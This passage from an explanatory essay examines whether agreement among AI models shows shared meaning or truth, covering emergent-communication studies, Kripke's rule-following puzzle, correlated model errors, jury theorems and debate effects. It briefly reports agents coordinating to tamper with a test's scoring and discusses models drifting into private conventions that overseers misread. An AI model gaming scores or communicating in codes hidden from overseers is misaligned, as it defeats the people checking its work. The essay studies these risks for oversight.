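The reply is convincing about why groups changed their letters, but it doesn't show that the models worked out how to coordinate without help from their training text. This matters little for the question of meaning, because people also learn from others how to coordinate, and what they settle on is still a convention. The models' belief that they faced a single opponent is a bigger problem, since agents can't have common knowledge of a group's behaviour if they don't know the group exists.

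The letters in this game don't stand for anything, so an agent that plays Q may fail to match its partner, but it hasn't said anything false.

### Words for things that agents can see

For a word to be true or false of something, its use has to answer to more than other agents' choices. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, gave two agents differently cropped versions of the same photograph. Each agent had its own fixed vision system and a language component that started from random weights. The speaker proposed a short string of symbols for the photograph, and the listener produced a string of its own. The listener then adopted the proposal with probability

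min( 1, P(what it sees | proposed string) / P(what it sees | its own string) ).

The listener always accepted a proposed string that fitted its view at least as well as its own string did, and sometimes accepted one that fitted worse. The agents took turns as speaker and learned from the strings they had adopted or kept. They got no reward for agreeing.

The table shows how similar the two agents' patterns of strings became, where 1 is a perfect match, and how often one agent's string led to the right one of ten photographs in the other agent's system. These are averages over a few runs, some of which differed widely.

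| Agents | Similarity of their strings | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Identical vision systems | 0.94 | 75.5% |
| Moderately different vision systems | 0.87 | 62.0% |
| Very different vision systems | 0.67 | 35.5% |
| Moderately different, with every proposal accepted | 0.77 | 15.8% |

When listeners accepted every proposal, the agents' strings were more alike than those of agents with very different vision, but they were almost useless for finding the photograph. The agents used only three or four different strings, compared with about 91 under the normal rule. Agents with very different vision shared fewer strings, each covering a wider range of photographs, and the strings fitted one agent's vision better than the other's. If this also holds between models and people, a shared vocabulary may preserve only the broad distinctions that both can make.

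Agents that perceive things in the same way may hardly need to communicate to agree. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught simple learning programs to apply nonsense words, such as "slithy" and "mimsy", to images. The programs shared one vision system but learned from different examples. They gave the same answer on 93.3% of test images without any feedback, and on 97.8% after six rounds of feedback based on the group's consensus. They agreed because the experiment taught them all the same words and they saw the images in the same way. Their use of the words matched without a convention in Lewis's sense, as with two models that learned the limit of 126 from the same web pages.

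Vera points out that a population can agree on the wrong label. This is possible in the experiment because the teaching determined which images "slithy" covers before the programs compared their answers.

In other experiments, agents coin the words themselves. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of up to 20 agents named computer-generated pictures of strange creatures, rocks and objects. In each round, two agents saw the same picture and each chose a three-syllable word for it, without knowing the other's choice. They succeeded if the words matched. Groups of every size reached 95% consensus. This took 16 rounds on average for two agents with three pictures, and about 4,570 for 20 agents with ten. The agents' vision system also linked each new word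 to English words that suited the picture.

The hearer could always see the picture, so the word never had to convey anything. The agents ended up with shared labels. To share a meaning, they would also have to apply the word to the same new things, and one agent should be able to use it to inform another that can't see the object. Ochiai and colleagues' agents meet a version of this second requirement, because one agent's string helps pick out the right photograph in the other's system. The agents that coined words would probably agree about new objects too, but largely because they all used the same vision system.

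### Plus and quus

Agreement about new cases is better evidence of a shared meaning than agreement about old ones, but nobody can test more than a finite number of cases. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke drew a radical conclusion from this. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

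*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. If she meant quus, she has just made a mistake, and the right answer was 5.

She might reply that she learned a general method, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result. But the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way, since she has only ever counted heaps up to a certain size. She might say instead that she was always disposed to answer 125. But a rule determines what she should answer, and she may be disposed to answer some sums incorrectly, for example by forgetting to carry a digit in long ones. She also has no disposition to add numbers that are too long for her to read in a lifetime.

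Access to a model's internals doesn't remove the problem. Suppose model A has never read a report with a count above 50,000. All its verdicts fit both the rule "contaminated means over 126" and the rule "contaminated means over 126 and no more than 50,000". Researchers could work out from the model's weights that it would call water with a count of 60,000 clean. They would still have to decide whether the model follows the second rule correctly or the first incorrectly. Kripke similarly argues that whether a calculating machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer meant it to compute.

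On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about the woman alone determines which rule she follows. Instead, he describes when other people may say that she means plus. They say so once her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her if she answers 5. Someone considered apart from any community has no such check, so nothing distinguishes answers that are right from answers that only seem right to that person. Kripke didn't endorse this argument as his own, and many scholars doubt that it was Wittgenstein's.

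Lewis's preference for natural properties offers a way to resist the sceptic without appealing to a community. If adding is a more natural operation than "quadding", then the woman meant plus because it is the better candidate. Like his other uses of naturalness, this requires a fact about which operations are natural, and a sceptic can refuse to accept that there is one.

### Can a whole community be wrong?

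Critics of the community view, including the philosopher Paul Boghossian, object that a community can misapply its own words. On a dark night, everyone might mistake a certain cow for a horse and call it a horse. If correct use were whatever the community would say, the cow would count as a horse. The same view would make "sample 1 is contaminated" true if the laboratory swapped two labels and every inspector in the state accepted the result.

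Kripke rejects the version of this view in which 125 is the right answer because most people would give it. Wittgenstein also distinguishes agreement in the language people use from agreement in their opinions. He compares language to measurement. Describing a way of measuring differs from reporting a result, but nobody would call an activity "measuring" if its results varied wildly from one attempt to the next.

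Besides giving verdicts, the inspectors' practice includes recounting colonies, drawing fresh samples and withdrawing a verdict when a better test contradicts it. By these standards, their shared verdict about the swapped bottle was wrong even before anyone discovered the swap. If repeated tests hardly ever agreed, "contaminated" would lose its use, and there would be no standard for calling any verdict wrong. So the practice requires inspectors to agree on most verdicts, but their agreement doesn't make any particular verdict true.

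This reply is weaker if none of a community's procedures could reveal the mistake. Before anyone knew about bacteria, people judged water by its look, taste and smell, and they might all have called a clear but infected stream "clean". If the meaning of "clean" depended only on how they used and checked the word, it's unclear whether they were wrong. An externalist can say that by "clean" they meant safe to drink, whatever made the water safe, and were wrong about the stream.

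The sceptic's question about the woman also applies to the community. A community has only ever added finitely many numbers, and all its answers fit some version of quus. A defender can answer that Kripke's Wittgenstein uses the community only to describe when people are entitled to say that someone means plus, not to supply the missing fact. That is consistent, but it gives up the idea of a deeper fact about meaning that two models could share.

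### Models that talk mostly to one another

If correctness depends on a practice, we need to know whose practice it is. A model that answers people's questions defers to human usage, which suggests that the model belongs to the human community. But AI agents increasingly write to other agents. Passaro and colleagues mention that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and coordinated to tamper with the scoring of a test.

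Agents don't automatically develop their own conventions by talking to one another. Only AI agents can post on Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) found that 93.5% of comments in the first few days received no reply. The agents had some distinctive phrases, such as "my human", which appeared in 9.4% of messages, but the words in that phrase keep their ordinary meanings. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that agents barely adapted to those they interacted with, and that phrases kept coming into use and dropping out again.

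The site's forums did develop different vocabularies. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, measured a 34% rise in the average difference between forums' word frequencies over about four months. But agents that stayed a long time didn't change how they wrote. Newcomers already resembled the forums they joined, and those that fitted in stayed active longer. This isn't a convention by Lewis's standard, because the agents aren't adapting their writing to one another's. Word frequencies also don't show what a word refers to, since one forum can use "memory" twice as often as another and mean the same thing by it.

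Agents that do adapt to each other could change a word's meaning. Suppose models A and B monitor the river together and, over thousands of messages, adjust to each other's reports until both use "contaminated" only for counts above 200. They describe a sample with a count of 150 as clean. If they still belong to the inspector's community, where the limit is 126, their report is false. If they have their own convention, "clean" means "200 or below" in their messages, and the report is true but misleads the inspector.

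The models' response to correction is some evidence of which description fits. If they withdraw the report when the inspector tells them the state's limit, they were probably trying to use her word and got it wrong. If they keep using 200 with each other but switch to 126 when they write to her, they have two conventions, much as doctors use some words differently with colleagues and with patients. Many cases will be less clear, because a model may accept a correction in one conversation and go back to 200 in the next.

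Over a longer period, a mistake can become correct usage. Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island, others copied him, and the name now refers to the island. If models write much of the text that later models and people learn from, the meaning of "contaminated" could change in the same way, and the inspector's successors might use the threshold of 200 too. Earlier reports that a count of 150 was clean would still be false by the standard in force when the models wrote them.

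Before then, an overseer who reads the models' messages as ordinary English will misunderstand them. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*. They asked one copy of GPT-4o to invent a concise code for describing ten images, and another copy to pick out the image being described. A receiver that wasn't told about the code chose correctly less often than one that was, by 10 to 15 percentage points for flags and 30 to 40 for arrangements of geometric shapes.

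A new meaning is harder to notice in a familiar word than in a coined one, which at least looks unfamiliar. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses pairs of models in which one turns an input into text and the other reconstructs the input from that text. The text counts as good if the reconstruction succeeds, so the pair can succeed through a private convention that a human reader doesn't share. If the inspector asked models A and B to define "contaminated", they might quote the official limit of 126 but keep using 200. She would learn more by giving them reports with counts between 126 and 200 and comparing their verdicts with her own.

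## How much evidence agreement between models provides

Once the inspector knows that models A and B use "contaminated" as she does, she can judge how strongly their agreement supports a verdict about the water from how accurate each model is and how often they make the same mistakes. In the best case, their mistakes are unrelated, and each further model that agrees makes the verdict much more certain. An eighteenth-century theorem describes this case.

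### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so a mistake by one judge doesn't make a mistake by another any more or less likely. Then the majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. For nine judges, the majority is right with probability

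Σ C(9, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(9 − *k*), summed over *k* = 5 to 9,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of nine. If *p* is 0.8, the result is 0.98. If *p* is 0.4, it is only 0.27, because a majority of judges who are usually wrong is wrong even more often. And if nine judges who are each right 80% of the time share every mistake, their majority is also right 80% of the time.

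Real panels fall between independence and complete overlap. Let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. The share of judges who answer correctly varies from question to question. For *n* independent judges, the variance of this share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Correlated errors multiply it by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, which gives the same variance as a smaller independent panel of

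*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

judges. This is the panel's *effective number of votes*. With nine judges and *r* = 0.44, it is 9/4.52, or about 2. More judges would barely help, since the number can't exceed 1/*r*, which is about 2.3 here.

The effective number of votes doesn't fully determine a majority's accuracy, because *r* describes only pairs of judges. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) points out that with three judges, the majority's accuracy also depends on how often all three are right together. In that study, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading calls on the same shares on the same days. Their mistakes had a correlation of 0.96, so their effective number of votes was 1.03. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while a majority of three independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

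### How often two models accept the same false claim

Consider only claims that are false. Let *p*₁ be the share of them that model A wrongly accepts, and *p*₂ the share that model B wrongly accepts. By definition, the correlation between their mistakes is

*r* = (P(both accept) − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Rearranging this gives the rate of false agreement:

P(both accept) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

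The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap from correlated errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the first term is 0.5%. A correlation of 0.3 adds about 2 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, because the two models can't both accept a false claim more often than model B does. Gorbett and colleagues point out that pairs of models with these error rates could therefore differ tenfold in how often they agree on something false.

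The share of agreed claims that are false also depends on how the models judge true claims and how many of the claims are true. The table assumes that the models wrongly reject true claims at the same rates, 10% and 5%, with the same correlation.

| Models' mistakes | Both accept a false claim | Both accept a true claim | Ratio | Agreed claims that are false, if half of all claims are false | Agreed claims that are false, if 90% of all claims are false |
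|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 85.5% | 171 | 0.6% | 5% |
| *r* = 0.3 | 2.5% | 87.5% | 36 | 2.7% | 20% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 5% | 90% | 18 | 5.3% | 33% |

The ratio measures how strongly agreement supports a claim. Model B's acceptance alone gives a ratio of 95 to 5, or 19. Agreement from an independent model A would multiply that ratio by nine. If the correlation between the models is 0.3, A's agreement only about doubles the ratio, and if A makes every mistake that B makes, A's agreement adds nothing.

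The last column applies when true claims are rare, as when a laboratory screens rivers of which only one in ten is contaminated. At *r* = 0.3, a fifth of the alarms that both models support would be false, even though each model is right at least 90% of the time.

### How often models share mistakes

Accurate models agree often even when their mistakes are unrelated. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Researchers therefore compare models' wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. In the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that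 mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Two models can easily choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers seem plausible to nearly everyone. These shared errors weaken the models' agreement as evidence, whether both models learned the answer from the same web page or would each have chosen it anyway.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more two models agree than their accuracy would predict. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

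Agreement between better models can be stronger evidence even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose two weak models each accept 30% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.2, and two strong models each accept 10%, with a correlation of 0.5. Both weak models accept the same false claim 13% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the strong models. But each weak model rejects 56% of the false claims that the other accepts, while each strong model rejects only 45%. So as models improve, their agreement can become more reliable even as each model becomes less useful as a check on the other.

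This weakness affects models that grade other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers from 39 models without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

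In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' mistakes was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When the task was to choose the better of two responses to a request, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine votes were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

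On the sentence pairs, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of language problems, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas the expected number for independent models was less than one. The majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1% of the time when at least one disagreed. Unanimity was therefore evidence that a verdict was right, but weaker evidence than it would have been from nine independent models, which would have been right about 99.98% of the time when they all agreed.

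The correct answer was defined as the one most people chose, so some of these "mistakes" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't explain the whole effect, because the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

Shared errors also limit how much averaging improves numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. Repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around that model's average. But the average errors of two models on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after adjusting for extreme values. Averaging many answers from one model therefore removes the scatter but leaves an error that other models largely share.

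A majority vote among models can score higher than most of them and still lower than the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports how 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Voting would still have been a good choice for anyone who didn't know which models were best, because the 15 models averaged about 0.75 and only four of them beat the vote. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is therefore too strong.

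They also found that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and inferred that the models collectively know the answers. This is very weak evidence for that conclusion, because if 15 people each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Combining models from different families

A common remedy is to combine models from different companies. In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, on five sets of true and false claims. They used two kinds of probe to read each model's verdicts from its internal states. With the first kind, the correlation between mistakes was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across families, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8% within families. With the second kind, the correlation was also lower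 across families, but false agreement was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within families.

The benefit was so small because about half of the false agreement came from the first term of its formula, *p*₁*p*₂, which depends only on the models' error rates. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

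Using probes to read the models' internal states, instead of using their text answers, reduced false agreement from about 13% to 9% because the probes made fewer mistakes. The mistakes they did make were at least as correlated between models as those in the text answers.

Other studies also found that model family makes only a modest difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, in its larger collection, sharing a developer and sharing an architecture each raised the rate of matching wrong answers by about seven percentage points. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most strongly correlated mistakes all came from different companies, and the top pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered the panel's effective number of votes to 1.9.

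### What verdicts can reveal without an answer key

An overseer can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and ask each model about the two claims separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on their rate of false agreement.

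Suppose models A and B judge 100 pairs of claims, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of these, both also accept the true claim, so the check detects a shared mistake. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look the same as those of two models that got the pair right.

Swapped labels in the laboratory would cause this kind of mistake. Both models would accept "the count in sample 1 is over 126" and reject "the count in sample 1 is 126 or less", so a test for contradictions would not reveal the problem. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in text answers, depending on the dataset. It works worst on models that have learned to answer opposite claims consistently, because almost none of their mistakes produce a contradiction.

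Gorbett and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the verdicts alone can give tighter limits without an added assumption. The rate of false agreement is at least the share of pairs on which both models accept both claims, and at most the share on which they accept at least one claim in common. The true rate could equal either limit. When both models accept one claim in a pair and reject the other, they are both right if the accepted claim is true and both wrong if it is false, but their verdicts are the same in either case. So if two models never contradict themselves and agree about every pair, their rate of false agreement could be anything from 0% to 100%.

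Learning the truth from agreement therefore requires an assumption about how models err. A common choice is that their mistakes are independent. Suppose three models answer an equal mix of questions whose answers are yes and no, and model *i* is right with probability *a*ᵢ whichever the answer is. Two models agree when they are both right or both wrong, so their rate of agreement *q*₁₂ satisfies

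2*q*₁₂ − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1).

The agreement rates of the three pairs of models give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 82% of the questions and each model is right more than half the time, each must be right 90% of the time.

Much less accurate models could produce the same verdicts. Suppose all three make the same mistake on 30% of the questions, and each is independently right on about 85% of the rest. Every pair still agrees on 82% of the questions, and all three agree on 73%, but each model is right on only about 59%. The independence assumption also failed in practice. When Gorbett and colleagues applied a standard method that assumes independence to film reviews, the method underestimated false agreement for most pairs.

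### Models that discuss before they agree

Developers also build systems in which several models, or several copies of one model, read each other's answers before they settle on a final one. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, had three copies of a model answer medical exam questions, each in a different specialist role. The copies then read a short report on all three analyses and voted again. The researchers repeated this with three models, on questions in English and Vietnamese.

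Discussion produced more unanimous votes but made agreement a worse guide to which answers were right. The chance that a right answer had more agreement than a wrong one, counting ties as half, fell from 62%–69% before discussion to 54%–57% afterwards. At 50%, agreement would be no help in identifying right answers. On the English questions, answers that were unanimous both before and after discussion were right 81% to 94% of the time, compared with 58% to 63% for answers that became unanimous after a two-to-one split. When the dissenter in a split had the right answer, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases.

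An overseer can avoid this loss by recording the votes before the discussion. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using those votes to decide which questions to pass to a clinician.

Some of the effect might come from letting models answer again rather than from discussion. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Who Convinced Whom?* by comparing debate with the same number of rounds of solitary reflection. Debate was slightly more accurate than a simple vote on the initial answers, but its rate of unanimous wrong answers was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than that of reflection. In longer debates, the votes of three copies of a model together provided little more evidence than a single vote.

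The arguments that the copies wrote often had little effect on their change of answer. When Batra and colleagues interrupted copies that had just read the others' messages and were about to change their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the answer they would later argue for. Among copies that reflected alone, 13% to 35% did.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round of debate. But in *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), the share of questions without a majority answer rose from 0.4% to 15.2% after one round of debate. When agents had to name a ground for each claim, they kept their consensus, and their reasoning matched more closely.

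Copies of a model can reach a consensus without influencing each other. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, re-ran people's group discussions of a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each copy of a DeepSeek model started from one participant's initial answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. The corresponding groups of copies did so 85% of the time in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. When Shao reworded the puzzle so that the copies couldn't recall the well-known answer, 98.7% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed, and 74% agreed on a wrong answer.

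Shao also hid the copies' messages from one another while they worked on the original puzzle. Full agreement in the chat groups dropped from 87% to 31%, so those groups had depended on discussion to agree. The reasoning groups still agreed 91% of the time, because the copies tended to reach the same answer separately.

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) tests what determines a group's final opinion by starting it from different initial opinions. For example, when agents estimated how much of the Earth's surface is water, groups of Qwen agents ended near the correct 71% wherever they started, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups ended near the average of the initial opinions the experimenter had supplied. The Qwen groups agreed on what a single copy would have said alone, and the other groups repeated what they had been given, so the number of agents who agreed added no evidence about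 the true figure in either case.

Over many exchanges, small shifts in opinion can lead a group to a false belief. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing a peer's opinion, and used the results to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. In simulations based on four of the models, most populations came to believe common misconceptions, whatever network connected the agents, while populations based on the other four tended to reject those misconceptions. All eight models were far smaller than the leading ones, which may behave differently.

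Dhayalkar proposes testing a model before using it in a group, by checking whether exchanges between two agents raise their confidence in known misconceptions. The test would have missed two of the four models whose populations came to believe the misconceptions, because in those two models such exchanges slightly lowered confidence on average.

### When voting helps

If an overseer asks one model the same question many times and takes a vote, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the vote's accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If its other answers are spread evenly over ten mistakes, a large vote will almost always be right. If it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the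 time, a large vote will almost always be wrong, while a single answer would still be right 40% of the time. Voting can thus work on open-ended problems even when errors are correlated, as long as the wrong answers are scattered.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where repeated answers from one model formed a wrong majority. For GPT-4.1, a stable preference for particular wrong answers accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on math competition problems. For five open models, it accounted for almost all of the agreement on both sets. Asking such a model the same question again mostly shows how strongly it prefers an answer.

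Choosing a group of models for diversity can make its votes more reliable. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 200 diverse groups of models with groups of similar capability. The diverse groups' votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests and more right answers on nine. Most of the gains the paper lists are small, such as 0.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions on a broad test of knowledge. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 and left more questions unanswered. This is a good trade-off for an overseer who can pass unanswered questions to a person.

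The overseer can also change how many votes a claim needs. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of false claims. If their mistakes are independent, a majority rule accepts 2.8% of false claims and a unanimity rule accepts 0.1%, though unanimity also rejects more true claims. If the judges share every mistake, both rules accept 10% of false claims. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, then used it to choose thresholds for cases where false acceptance and false rejection are not equally harmful.

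### Testing for independence

The most direct test uses questions with known answers. The overseer records which ones each model gets wrong, calculates how correlated the mistakes are for each pair of models, and compares the number of unanimous mistakes with the number expected if the models made mistakes independently. Some of the correlation may come from hard questions, so Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much human annotators had disagreed about them, then shuffled each model's mistakes within each group. This preserves the effect of difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, and removes other links between the models. The correlation averaged 0.06 over 10,000 shuffles and never reached the 0.39 he had observed.

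Human disagreement may not show which questions are hard for a model. If a question is easy for people but hard for every model, Kohli's test counts the models' shared failure as dependence. This is useful to an overseer, who needs to know about any shared failure that would make the models' agreement misleading.

The test questions should also resemble the models' real work. Gorbett and colleagues trained a program to detect false agreements from the models' internal states. It did well on the kind of claim it was trained on and much worse on other kinds. The inspector should therefore test models A and B on river reports rather than rely on their results in law or medicine.

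She can also check a random sample of the verdicts the models agree on. If a second laboratory checks 100 of them and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the agreed verdicts are wrong, because an error rate of 3% would produce at least one mistake in 100 about 95% of the time. The second laboratory has to draw its own water from the river, because recounting a mislabelled bottle would repeat the original mistake.

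## Whether human judgment can serve as the standard

A second laboratory can check the models' verdicts on the river because a bacteria count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Overseers also judge many things that no laboratory could test. Suppose the inspector asks model A to write to the owner of a leaking sewage pipe, and she finds the letter rude. Her reaction is more than evidence that the letter is rude, because rudeness has a lot to do with how people react. How much authority her verdict has depends on what makes a description like "rude" correct.

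### Politeness, policies and bacteria

Philosophers call a concept *response-dependent* if whether it applies to something depends on how people would respond to it. Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989. Politeness is a plausible example. On a simple account, a letter is polite if and only if suitable readers, in suitable conditions, would find it polite. Suitable readers know the local customs, and suitable conditions rule out haste and bad moods. The inspector can therefore be wrong about the letter, perhaps because she is tired or doesn't know how people in the owner's country write to strangers. But on this account, suitable readers in suitable conditions can't all be wrong about whether it is polite.

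A similar formula holds for bacteria. A sample has a count over 126 if and only if a careful inspector with perfect equipment would judge that it does. The philosopher Crispin Wright distinguished the two cases using the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. The letter is polite because suitable readers would find it so, whereas the inspector judges that the count is over 126 because it is over 126. Wright also required a description of the suitable conditions that doesn't make the formula trivial. The bacteria formula doesn't meet this requirement, since "perfect equipment" just means equipment that gives the right count.

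Written rules are a different case, because people create them but can still misapply them. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart compared two games. In the first, a scorer applies a scoring rule, and the scorer's decisions are final but can be mistaken. In the second, which Hart called "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so no decision can be wrong. Most company policies for AI models resemble the first game. If a policy forbids advice on drug doses and a reviewer approves an answer that contains some, the answer still breaks the policy, even if her approval is final.

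| Description | What makes it correct | What an overseer's verdict contributes |
|---|---|---|
| "This letter is polite" | How suitable readers would respond | One of the responses that matter, if she is a suitable reader |
| "This answer complies with the policy" | What the policy requires and what the answer contains | Possibly a final decision, but one that can be mistaken |
| "This pupil doesn't understand multiplication" | What the pupil thinks | Evidence |
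| "Sample 1 has a count over 126" | The bacteria in the water | Evidence |
| "This proof is valid" | Whether each step follows by the rules | Evidence |

Some descriptions combine these kinds. "Safe to swim in" depends on how many swimmers would fall ill and on how much illness people will accept. A state can decide what rate of illness is acceptable, but not at what bacteria count that rate occurs.

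### Whether models and people sort cases alike

Researchers often measure how similarly two judges apply a set of labels with Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance. Let *p*ₒ be the share of cases on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree if each used every label as often as now but at random. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Suppose two readers each call 80 of 100 letters polite. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. If each had called only 50 letters polite, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68. Kappa does not measure whether the readers are right, since two readers with the same prejudice can score 1.

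*Agreement Is Not Validity* used kappa to compare how people and models explain pupils' mistakes in mathematics. A pupil who gets a multiplication wrong may have a mistaken idea, such as that any number times zero is that number (a "conceptual gap"), or may know the method but slip in applying it (a "procedural slip"). Two researchers sorted 100 excerpts from online lessons into five such categories, or marked an excerpt as impossible to diagnose. They worked separately, then discussed the 29 excerpts they had labelled differently and agreed on a label for each without seeing the models' answers. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received the same category definitions, along with 17 worked examples.

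| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two researchers, before discussion | 0.588 |
| Each model with the researchers' consensus | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| The models' majority vote with the consensus | 0.568 |
| Each pair of models | 0.755 to 0.781 |

The models agreed with each other much more than with the people, and combining their answers by vote didn't bring the result closer to the human consensus. A newer Google model with the longest available reasoning time scored 0.594, so more reasoning didn't help either.

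The models mostly departed from the consensus in the same direction. Whatever other label the researchers had chosen, the models' most common error was to diagnose a conceptual gap. They marked only 9% or 10% of excerpts as impossible to diagnose, compared with 21% for the researchers. In one excerpt, a pupil correctly worked out two steps of a division, but the words then became unclear, so the final answer was missing. The researchers made no diagnosis, while all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

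The models' agreement with the consensus was close to the researchers' initial agreement with each other, but these are different comparisons, so they don't show that the models did about as well as a person. If every disputed excerpt ended up with a label that one of the two researchers had proposed, each researcher matched the consensus on about 85 of the 100 excerpts on average. That figure is biased in the researchers' favor because the consensus came from their own labels. A fairer comparison would use a third person who applied the definitions alone.

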